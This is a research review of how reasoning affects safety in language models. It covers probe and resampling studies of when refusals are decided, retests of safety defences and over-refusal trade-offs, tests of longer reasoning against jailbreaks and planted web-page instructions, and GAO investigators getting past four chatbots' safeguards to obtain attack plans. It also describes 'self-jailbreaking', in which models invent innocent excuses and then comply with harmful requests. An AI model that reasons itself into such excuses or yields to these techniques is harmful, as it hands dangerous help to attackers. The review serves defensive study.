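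In their most direct test, Ri and colleagues turned thinking off. They sampled 32 answers to each request with reasoning and 32 without, and compared the majority outcomes. The outcome was the same for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and on whether the requests were harmful. Thinking reduced either harmful compliance or over-refusal, but never both. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests when they could think. GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained by deliberative alignment, refused more of both, apparently because reasoning made it more cautious in general. A model trained to reason before every answer may also behave oddly when it has to answer without reasoning, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of reasoning.

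### Several chains for one request

Yamaguchi and colleagues sampled five chains of thought for each of 2,446 requests and five final answers from each chain. A judge scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. If the outcome were fixed before the reasoning began, the scores should vary about as much within a single chain as across all 25 answers to a request.

Suppose a model writes two chains of reasoning for the stop-sign question and gives five answers after each. It refuses every time after one chain, scoring 0, and complies every time after the other, scoring 1. The standard deviation within each chain is 0. Across all ten answers it is 0.5, because the mean is 0.5 and every score is 0.5 away from it. In this case, the outcome can be predicted from the chain but not from the request alone. If the chain made no difference, each one would lead to a mixture of refusals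 and compliant answers, and the standard deviation within chains would stay close to 0.5.

The table shows average standard deviations for the four models.

| Model | Across all answers to a request | Within one chain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Some of this fall would occur even if the chain had no effect. If a model complies in one of 25 answers, the standard deviation is about 0.20 across all the answers but averages only 0.08 within chains, because four of the five chains have no variation. The averages for the three distilled models are therefore weaker evidence than they look. GPT-OSS-20B's spread fell to a fifteenth of its original size, which is too large a drop to explain this way.

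Individual requests give stronger evidence. Every model had some requests for which the spread was near 0.5 overall and near 0 within chains, as in the stop-sign example. If each answer were an independent coin toss, the chance of all five chains giving unanimous answers would be about one in a million. Only the randomly sampled reasoning differed between chains, so for these requests the chain must have determined the outcome.

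The researchers then looked for the point in the reasoning where the outcome was settled. For two of the models, they chose 32 of these requests and cut a chain of reasoning after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on. From each cut, the model wrote the rest of the reasoning and the answer ten times, a method called resampling. If the ten results start to agree after a particular sentence, that sentence probably helped settle the outcome.

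In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the spread fell sharply near the start of the reasoning, often after a single sentence. Openings with almost the same meaning could lead to opposite results. For one plainly harmful request, the average compliance score over 15 continuations was 0.98 after one opening and 0.00 after another. Openings that described the request as coming from another person mostly led to refusal. The same openings had broadly similar effects on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from the same teacher. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that a model trained to imitate a teacher's reasoning chains may pick up the form of deliberation without its full function.

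The outcome emerged more gradually during GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning. This is some of the best evidence that a model trained by deliberative alignment uses its chain of thought to decide, but the comparison has weaknesses. GPT-OSS-20B is larger than the distilled model, most of its training was different, and the two models were given different requests. The published examples for the distilled model include a request for help with identity theft, while those for GPT-OSS-20B include a request for a social media post arguing against surrogacy. GPT-OSS-20B refuses most requests that are clearly harmful, whatever it writes in its reasoning, so a search for requests with mixed outcomes will mainly find borderline ones. Perhaps any model would take longer to decide on those.

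Refusal may also depend jointly on the written reasoning and the model's internal state. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found that it did in one distilled model.

### How both results can be true

A probe compares one request with another, while resampling compares different chains for the same request. At the first token, a model's internal state is almost the same every time it receives a given request, so the probe makes almost the same prediction whether or not the chain will end in refusal. It would be wrong about half the time in the stop-sign example, but it can still score well overall if such requests are rare. GPT-OSS-20B's low overall spread suggests that they are, which agrees with Ri and colleagues.

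Reasoning may cause an outcome even if that outcome is predictable beforehand. For example, a model might comply with a certain role-play request if it answered immediately, but always recall a rule and refuse if it reasoned first. A probe fitted to final outcomes would learn that such requests end in refusal and could predict this perfectly from the first token, even though the reasoning reversed the outcome every time.

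Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, make the same point formally for mathematics problems. They distinguish a model's commitment, the probability that its answer would be correct if it stopped now, from its verdict, the probability that its final answer will be correct. Two chains of reasoning can both have a verdict of 50% while their commitments are 75% and 25%. Further reasoning would hurt the first and help the second, but a forecast of the final answer would be the same for both. Researchers therefore have to measure both quantities at the same point in a chain to find out what reasoning does.

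Zhou and colleagues inserted a misleading hint into 90 reasoning chains that had already reached the correct answer. The model was then right 32% of the time when it had to answer immediately and 94% of the time when it could continue reasoning.

Ri and colleagues' cuts have a similar limitation, because they seem to have made the model answer right after each cut instead of letting it finish reasoning. If so, the agreement among answers at the 20% mark shows that the model had a stable answer at that point, but not that the remaining 80% of the reasoning would have left it unchanged. They also compared outcomes with thinking switched on and off, which partly addresses this limitation. The comparison suggests that reasoning often doesn't change the majority outcome, though in some cases it changed up to 30% of majority outcomes.

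It is also unclear whether the model uses what the probe detects, because a linear probe tests only whether a model's state contains some information (*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2026). For example, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, built a classifier that detects harmful requests from Qwen3-8B's state at the end of a prompt. It scored 92 out of 100 on WildJailbreak, measured by F1, which penalises both missed harm and false alarms. The state therefore contained usable information about harm, yet Ri and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B complied with 86% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts they sent it.

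The first-token probe might therefore detect how harmful a request looks, which influences the later decision to refuse but is distinct from it. A small medical study, *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), found a similar order of events. In 11 of 14 unsafe clinical requests that a model refused, a safety concern appeared in its internal state while it was still reading. Refusal language appeared during reading in only 5 of the 14, but in all 14 once the model was writing. In six other cases, the same concerns appeared, but no refusal formed at any stage and the model complied.

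The probe might also be tracking the text that the model is about to write instead of its eventual conclusion, a possibility that *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns about. This would matter for distilled models, where the opening sentence can determine the outcome.

Altering an early signal inside a model is a stronger test of whether the signal drives a decision than only reading it. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used such a signal to predict whether a model would call a software tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Altering the signal changed the choice in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the model often justified the new choice in its chain of thought. So an early signal can drive both the behaviour and the reasoning, at least for tool use.

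### Which disguises the studies covered

Ri and colleagues used 2,500 harmful requests, all disguised in some way. Of these, 2,000 came from WildJailbreak and 500 from FORTRESS, a set of adversarial prompts that experts wrote about threats to national security and public safety. Both sets disguise requests by changing their frame or purpose, and Ri and colleagues describe no ciphers or other encodings in either. Yamaguchi and colleagues mostly used plainly worded harmful requests and borderline ones. The studies share two models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, but tested them on very different requests.

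The models complied with harmful requests much more often when the requests were written as jailbreaks. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, complied with 4% of AdvBench's plain requests, 23% of the WildJailbreak prompts and 45% of the FORTRESS prompts. The harmless requests looked alarming but were not written in a matching jailbreak form, so the results do not provide a harm gap for these disguises.

The evidence suggests that disguises using role-play, fiction or false reasons often take effect while the model reads the request. This fits Chowdhury and colleagues' finding that role-play had already weakened the distinction between harmful and harmless requests by the start of the reply.

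Early prediction should work less well when the model has to decode a request first, though neither study tested this. If a model can only solve a cipher by writing out the steps, its state at the first token cannot yet reflect what the message asks for. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) provides indirect support. On MMLU, which mainly tests recall, probes could predict the model's final answer from the start of the reasoning. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, the probes' accuracy started much lower and rose gradually as the model reasoned.

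A first-token probe on encoded requests would test this directly. Researchers could reuse the conditions from Zhang and colleagues, with harmful and harmless requests in plain text, in the template alone and in the encoding. They would need a cipher that the model can decode only by writing out the decoding. Each form would also need its own probe, since one fitted to plain text might fail on encoded text only because the internal states differ.

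The researchers would apply the probes at the first token and again just after the model has written out the decoded request. If the inference is right, AUROC for encoded requests should start near 0.5 and rise sharply once the decoded text appears. In the template-only condition, AUROC should be high from the start because there is nothing to decode. The model would have to refuse only some of the encoded requests, because a probe has nothing to predict if the model refuses them all. The researchers could also replace a harmful decoded sentence in the chain with a harmless one. If the model then stopped refusing, the written text must have helped cause the refusal.

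### Nine defences, tested again

Many defences rely on the assumption that more or better safety reasoning will improve a model's decisions. Ri and colleagues retested nine of them on the same four models. Three add safety reminders or checks while the model reasons, and six retrain the model. None of the 36 combinations of model and defence lowered both attack success and over-refusal.

STAR-1's policy-reasoning examples had opposite effects on different models.

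| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after STAR-1 | Over-refusal before | Over-refusal after STAR-1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 41.0% | 6.0% | 45.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 39.2% | 21.2% | 49.8% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 35.8% | 38.5% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 71.7% | 44.9% | 14.8% |

Qwen3-8B's refusals rose by 46 points on harmful requests and by almost 40 on harmless ones, so it became more cautious in general, with little sign of better judgement. A separate retest in *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) supports this. It found that STAR-1 raised Qwen3-8B's over-refusal on XSTest from 2% to 45%.

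In GPT-OSS-20B, by contrast, attack success nearly tripled. The most likely explanation is that the new examples disrupted safety reasoning that OpenAI had already trained into the model. SafeKey, a method that builds on STAR-1's examples, raised attack success about as much, to 71.0%. ThinkSafe, which trains a model on its own chains of thought, lowered attack success to 18.8%, but over-refusal rose from 44.9% to 52.3%. Policy reasoning written by another model may help models with little safety training but harm those that already have their own way of reasoning about policy.

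The attack success figures depend heavily on how answers are scored. Ri and colleagues count any answer that isn't a refusal as compliance, even if it contains nothing dangerous. Yang, Yu and colleagues used a classifier that detects unsafe content and found that 40% of WildJailbreak attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded, compared with 86% in Ri and colleagues' results. Some of the difference may come from the choice of prompts.

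Requiring improvement on both measures is also a demanding standard. RAPO, a defence that rewards a model for matching its safety analysis to the risk of the request, raised Olmo-3-7B-Think's refusals of harmful requests by 53 points and its refusals of harmless ones by 29. The model then refused half of the harmless requests, which few users would accept, but it had become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The result is not good evidence about unfamiliar disguises, though, because RAPO's training includes 300 examples from WildJailbreak's own training set.

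The retest also examined whether the defences gave the reasoning more influence over the answer. The three defences that add reminders mostly reduced how often the reasoning changed direction, including changes that affected the answer. Retraining with STAR-1 or SafeKey made the outcome harder to predict from the first token, lowering AUROC by 0.11 on average, but did not clearly increase the number of changes that affected the answer. The retrained models reasoned differently, but there was little sign that their reasoning had more influence on the outcome.

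### Repairing the first token

Yang, Yu and colleagues looked for when safety fails in three distilled DeepSeek reasoning models. They compared each with an ordinary chat model from the same family and measured how strongly each model's internal state pointed in directions associated with refusal. This signal was fairly similar in both kinds of model while they read a harmful request. At the first generated token, it stayed strong in the chat models but dropped sharply in the reasoning models.

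This is compatible with Ri and colleagues' results, because the average signal can fall for all requests while differences between requests still predict which ones the model will refuse. The drop also isn't a sure sign of an unsafe answer. The reasoning models nearly always began with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", even when they went on to refuse, and one of them showed a similar drop on harmless requests.

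When the researchers made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B start its reasoning with the word "Safety", attack success on StrongREJECT fell from 37% to 4%. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version, it fell from 49% to 20%. Strengthening the refusal signal directly at that position worked about as well. So although the model's state after reading a request may predict what it will do without intervention, changing the first word of its reasoning can still change the outcome.

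Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*, found something similar in models that reason about text and images. Their system checks each reasoning step and adds a short safety reminder if the step looks unsafe. Reminders in the first one to three steps were usually enough to keep the rest of the response safe. Without a reminder, the models almost never produced a safe next step under attack, even when the researchers took the best of 20 samples. The jailbreak had made the models very unlikely to start reasoning safely on their own, but they could still do so with a reminder.

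Yang, Yu and colleagues used their finding to build a defence called SafeToken, which adds one artificial token just before the reasoning and trains only that token's numbers. On the distilled Llama model, attack success fell from 37% to 2% on StrongREJECT and from 51% to 23% on WildJailbreak. Over-refusal on XSTest rose from 5% to 12% for that model and from 13% to 37% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version.

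The researchers suggest that the repair is less effective against strong jailbreaks because these act earlier, before the model starts to write. SafeToken helps when a model has recognised the harm but loses the tendency to refuse as it begins its answer. If a disguise has already made the request look harmless, the token has little recognition to act on. Chowdhury and colleagues found that role-play leaves much of the internal harm signal intact, whereas Karne found that indirect wording weakens it. If the researchers' explanation is right, which they did not test, a first-token repair should work better against role-play, and reasoning that starts by restating what the user actually wants should be more useful against indirect wording.

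## Whether longer reasoning helps, and where ambiguity stops it

If a chain of thought can change whether a model refuses, a longer one might improve its decisions. This is easier to test cleanly than most claims about reasoning, because researchers can vary how long a model reasons without changing its training.

OpenAI published such a test in January 2025, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). The researchers attacked o1-preview (an early version of o1) and the smaller o1-mini at several levels of reasoning effort. They raised the effort with the same setting that improves the models' ordinary performance. They did not train the models against these attacks or tell them what kind of attack to expect.

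The usual way to make a model robust is adversarial training, which solves

min_*f* E[ max_{*t* ∈ *T*} *L*(*f*(*t*(*x*)), *y*) ]

Here *x* is a request, *y* is the right response, *t* is a change to the request, such as a disguise, that leaves the right response the same, and *L* measures the model's error. For each request, the developer finds the change in the set *T* that increases the error most, then adjusts the model *f* to reduce that error. This requires knowing *T*, and nobody can list every disguise in advance. More reasoning requires no such list, so any gain from it is relevant to disguises that the developer did not foresee.

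### Longer reasoning about clear rules

Many of the tasks had nothing to do with harm. In one group, the model received a sum such as 74 + 98 and an instruction to ignore everything between two tags. The attacker wrote the text between the tags and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer, so it was clear whether an attack had worked.

One attack filled the space between the tags with examples of the wrong behaviour. At any fixed number of examples, its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In another, a language model wrote an attack, saw how it had failed and tried again, up to 25 times. The researchers also optimized the numbers that represent a token inside the model, which an ordinary user cannot do. More reasoning helped against this attack too in almost every task, but an attacker with enough of these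 artificial tokens still often succeeded.

In a more realistic task, the model received a question and a web page containing the answer. The researchers had added instructions to the page telling the model to output a particular word. With enough reasoning, the attack's success rate fell to zero in most settings.

The decline was not always smooth. When the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the correct answer, the attack failed at the lowest levels of reasoning, became more successful as reasoning increased, and then failed again. Zaremba and colleagues think the model initially had too little computation to do what the attacker wanted. Ciphers might produce a similar curve, where a little reasoning could be more dangerous than none, because a model has to decode a harmful request before it can comply.

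Longer reasoning does not always protect the model. At all but the lowest effort setting, attacks succeeded more often when the model's reasoning was among the longest 5% for that setting than when its length was typical. Zaremba and colleagues call this "nerd sniping" and suggest that the model gets stuck in unproductive loops. Difficult attacks might also cause both the long reasoning and the failures.

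### Longer reasoning about harmful requests

The results for harmful requests depended on who wrote the disguise. The researchers first combined 60 requests from StrongREJECT with 35 known jailbreaks and scored the models by goodness@0.1, the strict measure used in OpenAI's o1 announcement. Scores rose almost steadily as the models reasoned more.

In the next test, the attacking model could rephrase each request as it liked instead of using ready-made jailbreaks. It succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Longer reasoning also did not clearly reduce the success rate of past-tense requests combined with many examples of compliance, which reached 25% in some conditions.

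Zaremba and colleagues read the answers and concluded that many of these successful attacks were not really failures of the model. The attacker usually began by removing any sign of bad intent, and the remaining question was often one that OpenAI's policy allows. In one example, the attacker asked how people had got away with plagiarism in the past. The model described copying without attribution and rewording other people's sentences, and the automatic grader counted this as help with wrongdoing. The researchers saw nothing illegal in it. They add that human reviewers often disagree about such answers too.

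The examples support this explanation, even though it is convenient for OpenAI, which wrote the policy and trained the model. It means that the attack success rate in this test partly measures disagreement between the grader and the policy, which more reasoning by the model could not remove.

A test with human attackers largely avoids the problem, because expert reviewers judged the answers by OpenAI's own policies. Forty testers tried to get o1-preview to break its rules on erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremism and self-harm, without knowing which of five effort levels they were facing. They continued until 20 prompts had worked at each level. The researchers then tested each level on the 80 prompts that had worked at the other four.

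| Reasoning effort | Success of prompts from other levels | Average attempts per successful attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

Going from the lowest reasoning level to the highest roughly doubled the number of attempts attackers needed per success, as the chance of success per attempt fell from about 9% to about 4%. That difference is probably real, but 20 successes at each level are too few to distinguish the three middle levels by the number of attempts needed. The success rates for prompts taken from other levels slightly favour the higher levels, because the highest level faced prompts that had beaten weaker settings, while the lowest faced prompts that had beaten stronger ones.

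This is good evidence that longer reasoning helps with realistic harmful requests when the judge and the model apply the same policy. The effect was much smaller than in the arithmetic tasks, where attack success approached zero. The testers sent no matching harmless requests, so some of the added resistance could be over-refusal.

### What a model needs besides time

Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions that have to hold for a model to respond safely under attack:

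1. The model can divide its input into parts, so that it can tell instructions from data and knows which instructions take priority.
2. A safety policy exists that sets out what is allowed and how to resolve conflicts.
3. The model knows this policy, either from its prompt or from training.
4. The model can apply the policy to cases unlike those in its training.

They say their results concern only the last condition. That may be a little too modest, since a model that ignores instructions planted in a web page has also separated instructions from data. But longer reasoning cannot supply a missing policy, and a model that never learned a rule may not be able to work it out.

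They compare the policy to law and the model to a judge. They tested whether judges make fewer mistakes when they have more time, using clear laws so that any mistake had to be the judge's. But suppose the law forbids "helping with plagiarism" and does not say whether helping write a history of plagiarism counts. However long a judge thinks, they may still not reach the answer that the lawmakers, or a grader, had in mind.

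The formula for adversarial training has the same difficulty, because it keeps the right response *y* the same after the change *t*. If an attacker rewrites "What tools do I need to cut down a stop sign?" as a question about how road crews replace damaged signs, the right response may well change from a refusal to an answer. The model might still give some of the same facts in response to both questions. Whether the second is a disguised version of the first depends on how much those facts would help a vandal, and a policy has to specify how much help is too much.

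### Budget forcing on open models

Zaremba and colleagues said little about how OpenAI's effort setting works, and other researchers cannot inspect o1. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using a simple method called budget forcing.

Budget forcing fixes the length of the reasoning in advance. When the model reaches the limit, the researchers insert the marker that ends its reasoning and the words "Final Answer:", so it has to answer at once. If it tries to finish early, they add the word "Wait," and it keeps reasoning. Wu and colleagues used budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

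Longer reasoning made most of the models better at ignoring instructions planted in a document. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, ignored about 35% of them with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. Its success rate at protecting a secret in its prompt from users who tried to extract it also rose, from about 60% to about 80%.

The extra reasoning made almost no difference for harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of the requests in SORRY-Bench at every reasoning budget, and the other models' rates also changed little. Wu and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are inherently ambiguous, which is close to OpenAI's explanation. Some of the 30% that Qwen3-8B answered may be requests its developer would allow.

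The tasks differ in more than ambiguity. The prompts for planted instructions explicitly told the model not to follow anything else in the document, and Wu and colleagues credit much of the gain to this. Their test of harmful requests relied on whatever the models had already learned about refusing, which for some models was little. In terms of the four conditions, the models may have lacked both knowledge of a policy and a clear policy. The results for models fine-tuned on STAR-1 count against missing knowledge as an explanation. These models had learned to reason about a written policy, yet Wu and colleagues report no significant benefit from longer reasoning on these requests for any group of models. Putting the same clear policy in the prompt at every reasoning budget would help to separate the two explanations.

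The harmful requests were also plainly worded, so a model could understand them with little reasoning. The test didn't include requests that need decoding, where reasoning should be most useful.

All these figures are based only on the final answer. If users can see the reasoning, as they can with most open models, a harmful detail there may be as useful to them as one in the answer. If each token has at least a probability *p* of revealing something harmful, whatever came before it, the probability of a leak in *L* tokens is at least 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*. With *p* at 1 in 10,000, that is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The risk per token is probably lower once the reasoning has reached a refusal, so the real increase may be slower. Still, when Wu and colleagues scored the reasoning itself, the models' safety on harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% as the reasoning budget grew. Hiding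 the reasoning avoids much of this risk, unless attackers can get the model to reveal it.

### Thinking switched on and off

Some studies compare thinking with no thinking. As described earlier, Ri and colleagues found that thinking mostly shifted refusals of harmful and harmless requests in the same direction. The results of two studies from 2026 are no more encouraging.

Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, used a general-purpose language model to screen messages to the Singapore government's public chatbots for attacks. They tested the system on 770 harmless messages, including real instructions that look like attacks, and 159 attacks that used false emergencies, fiction, program code and claims of special authority. With thinking off, GPT-5.1 caught 79% of the attacks and wrongly flagged only three harmless messages. Turning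 thinking on lowered the F1 score of every model in the comparison, including models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

However, the judges were reasoning even with thinking off. They had instructions to strip away any fictional, academic or technical framing, identify the core request, rate its possible harm, and criticize their own draft verdict before giving a final one. The comparison therefore shows the effect of adding free-form thinking to a structured analysis that the model already writes. The added thinking was also limited, to 1,024 tokens for the Google and Anthropic models and to the "low" setting for OpenAI's.

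The structured analysis seems to have helped. All the judges scored higher with these instructions than with a set from OpenAI that calls for a verdict directly. The two sets also contain different rules, so the analysis may not explain the whole improvement. Even so, for this kind of disguise, a model may gain more from asking the right questions than from reasoning for longer. The study used only 159 attacks, so small differences in F1 could be due to chance. It also measured how well models spot attacks, not whether they refuse them.

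Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, report that reasoning-enhanced models were more vulnerable to jailbreaks under every defensive prompt tested, a result they call the "think mode paradox". Their six attacks included invented personas, poems and instructions not to refuse.

Comparisons like these often change more than whether the model reasons. The reasoning version of a model may have had extra training that weakened its refusals, and switching modes can change the prompt format or how much text the model can write. Varying the length of reasoning within one mode, as OpenAI did with o1-preview, is a better test because it leaves fewer other explanations for a change, though it doesn't test whether a model would be safer with no reasoning at all.

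### When the purpose is not in the text

A request in Base64 contains everything a model needs to judge it, and reasoning can bring that information out. A false reason is different. Suppose someone claims to work for the highways department and asks which tools will cut through a signpost. Bayes' rule gives the odds that this person is a vandal after the model has read the request *x*:

odds(vandal | *x*) = odds(vandal) × P(*x* | vandal) / P(*x* | worker)

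If vandals write exactly what honest workers write, the fraction on the right is 1, and reading the request doesn't change the odds. Thinking about it for 16,000 tokens doesn't change them either, because the chain of thought comes from the same text and adds no new evidence about the person who wrote it.

Real liars are less perfect than this. A highways worker would probably know which saws the depot keeps, so a model that reasons about the claim might notice that the question is odd. That can help a little, but an attacker with several attempts can learn to write a more convincing request.

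Reasoning can still help with the decision, even when it can't reveal the purpose. Let *π* be the probability that the asker means harm, *B* the benefit of an answer to an honest asker, and *H* the damage it would do in the wrong hands. Answering does more good than harm if

(1 − *π*)*B* > *πH*

If one in a thousand people asking a question is a vandal, the harm *H* from answering the vandal would have to be 999 times the benefit *B* of answering each of the others to justify a refusal. The harm from answering a question about saws is far too small for that. The harm from giving instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands of people might be large enough, even if nearly everyone who asks is a student. A model can estimate *B* and *H* from what it knows about the world, so it can still usefully reason about the consequences of an answer when reasoning about the asker doesn't help.

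If a harmful request is split into harmless-looking parts within one conversation, a model may be able to work out the purpose, as with a cipher. Small reasoning models with extra safety training sometimes failed to do this, as described earlier. Le and colleagues have their judge read the whole conversation because messages that look innocent separately can form an attack. But if someone sends the parts from different accounts or to different companies' models, no model has the information it needs to work out the purpose, as with a false reason.

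### GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested how well the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok held up against a persistent user (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Investigators randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a bombing scenario and the other two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid.

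All four chatbots' safeguards responded at some point by refusing, removing material or suspending the account, but investigators got around them with what GAO calls common techniques. Each chatbot produced a plan in under 12 hours. After doing its own research and surveillance and interviewing experts, GAO judged all four plans sufficient to act on. GAO notes that the information was not new, but the chatbots put it together in hours rather than the weeks or months it would otherwise have taken.

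That kind of help is hard to see in any single answer. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a blog post about the tests, says OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found that three fell short of its current policy. If that count is right, less than 1% of the answers broke the rules in a series of exchanges that ended with a usable plan. The count alone doesn't show whether those three answers contained everything that mattered or the plan came mostly from the 322 that OpenAI considered acceptable.

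The tests are strong evidence that a patient, ordinary user could get past the safeguards of all four products. They are much weaker evidence about reasoning, because GAO did not compare different amounts of it. According to Brinsa, GAO also withheld the techniques, so it isn't clear whether the investigators hid their purpose, split it into parts, or just persisted. The early refusals suggest that the purpose was visible at some stage. If the later messages came in the same conversation, the model could have used its earlier refusal as a good reason for continued caution. In a new conversation, it would have had only the new text to use.

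### Judging the answer instead of the asker

OpenAI's safe-completion training, described earlier, is partly a response to this problem, because it has the model judge its own answer more than the user's intent. In the inequality above, this puts more weight on *H*, which the model can estimate, and less on *π*, which it often can't. The model can also lower *H* by leaving out the dangerous details, so it doesn't have to choose between a full answer and none.

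Yuan and colleagues found that the change improved safety mainly on prompts whose purpose was unclear. This fits the account, because a model reasoning longer about intent would have had the least evidence to use on those prompts.

Some honest users get less help as a result. Suppose a complete answer to the question about igniting a pyrotechnic material scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, while general guidance scores 0.5 and 1. Training rewards the product of the two scores, so it favours the guidance, at 0.5, over the complete answer, at 0.27. A fireworks engineer with a good reason for asking then gets no figures. On prompts about illicit behaviour, though, the study's human reviewers usually found the safe-completion answer at least as helpful as the other version's.

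Judging the answer doesn't remove ambiguity from the policy, either. OpenAI's newer rule on crime depends on whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier, and people can disagree about that as much as they disagree about intent. The plagiarism answer that OpenAI's researchers and their grader judged differently would be borderline under this rule too. Clear thresholds for particular subjects, such as a ban on exact quantities for explosives, would give a model something definite to apply when it reasons for longer, but attackers could also stay just below them more easily.

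A harmful task split into parts remains difficult to detect because each part can seem acceptable on its own. A developer could score the safety of everything the user has received so far instead of only the latest answer. This might catch a plan that someone assembles over hundreds of messages in one conversation, but it would also make the model warier of people, such as safety engineers and crime novelists, who ask many honest questions about a dangerous subject.

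## Where reasoning models still comply

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) found that some reasoning models invent their own innocent reasons for harmful requests. They asked one model for a plan to steal customers' card details from a shop. In its chain of thought, the model noted that card theft is a serious crime, then suggested that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences. The user had said nothing about security work, but the model wrote the plan.

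In other chains of thought, the model assumed the request was hypothetical or meant for a story, pointed to some good an answer might do, or speculated about legal exceptions. Attackers use much the same arguments in persuasion and role-play jailbreaks, but here the model came up with them itself, without anyone trying to deceive it. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking.

### Reasoning training without a policy

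Yong and Bach tested nine open reasoning models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, including two of the distilled DeepSeek models that Yamaguchi and colleagues studied. Developers had trained all nine to reason about subjects such as mathematics, science and code. Yong and Bach sent the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, without a jailbreak, to each model and to the model it was built from. The original models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 5% of the requests, compared with between 60% and 95% for the reasoning models.

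The researchers set a low threshold, counting an answer as unsafe if it scored at least 2 on a scale from 1 (completely safe) to 5. They also fixed the reasoning at 500 tokens, which is short for these models. A higher threshold or longer reasoning might change the exact rates, but a higher threshold would have to exclude nearly all the answers counted as unsafe to close a gap this large.

The effect appeared whether the models had learned to reason from examples, through reinforcement learning, or both. The s1.1 models learned from only 1,000 examples of science problems and puzzles. Yong and Bach found none of the usual excuses, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical", in those examples, so the models probably didn't learn them by imitation.

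The researchers used GPT-5 to search the chains of thought for excuses. On 250 chains they had labelled by hand, it flagged 93% of the chains that contained an excuse, and 94% of the chains it flagged contained one. Excuses preceded between 20% and 60% of the unsafe answers, depending on the model, so they can't explain the whole rise. Even if the model with the lowest attack success rate, 60%, also had the highest share of excuses, 60%, preventing every unsafe answer that followed an excuse would still leave an attack success rate of 24%, far above the original models' 5%.

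The models usually identified the requests as harmful. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the chain of thought correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. Three of the reasoning models also labelled 95% to 99% of the requests unsafe when asked directly. The second result is weaker evidence because every request in the test was harmful, so a model that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 100%.

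Yong and Bach measured how excuses change the internal state of s1.1-7B along two directions, one for compliance and one for perceived harm, extending a method that Zhao and colleagues used on chat models. In 102 cases of self-jailbreaking, an excuse raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the perceived-harm score by 2.9. The researchers then went back to the point just before each excuse and had the model rewrite the sentence until it contained no excuse. The new sentences changed the compliance score by only −0.2 and the perceived-harm score by 0.1, both within the margin of error. Everything before the sentence was the same, so the excuse itself must have caused the shift.

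To test whether the drop in perceived harm changed the answer, the researchers raised the perceived-harm signal again just after the excuse and let the model continue. Without this increase, about 90% of the answers outlined how to carry out the request. Larger increases produced more refusals.

However, the problem starts before the excuse. At the last token of the request, before any reasoning, s1.1-7B already leaned towards compliance, while the chat model it came from leaned strongly against it. Ri and colleagues also found that the outcome is often predictable from the first token. Reasoning training seems to have made the model more likely to comply, and the excuse then removed its remaining resistance.

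Yong and Bach also use self-jailbreaking to explain SafeChain's earlier finding that reasoning models became substantially safer when forced to answer without thinking. If they are right, the chain of thought causes much of the models' unsafe behavior. But the models may instead become safer because answering immediately returns them to the format in which they first learned to refuse.

### Fifty safety examples

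Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B from the original chat model, adding only 50 of STAR-1's examples of reasoning about a safety policy to the 1,000 reasoning examples. The new model refused more than 95% of the harmful requests in the safety tests, and its scores in mathematics and science did not fall. STAR-1 had used 1,000 safety examples on models that could already reason, so preserving refusals during reasoning training may take fewer examples than restoring them afterwards.

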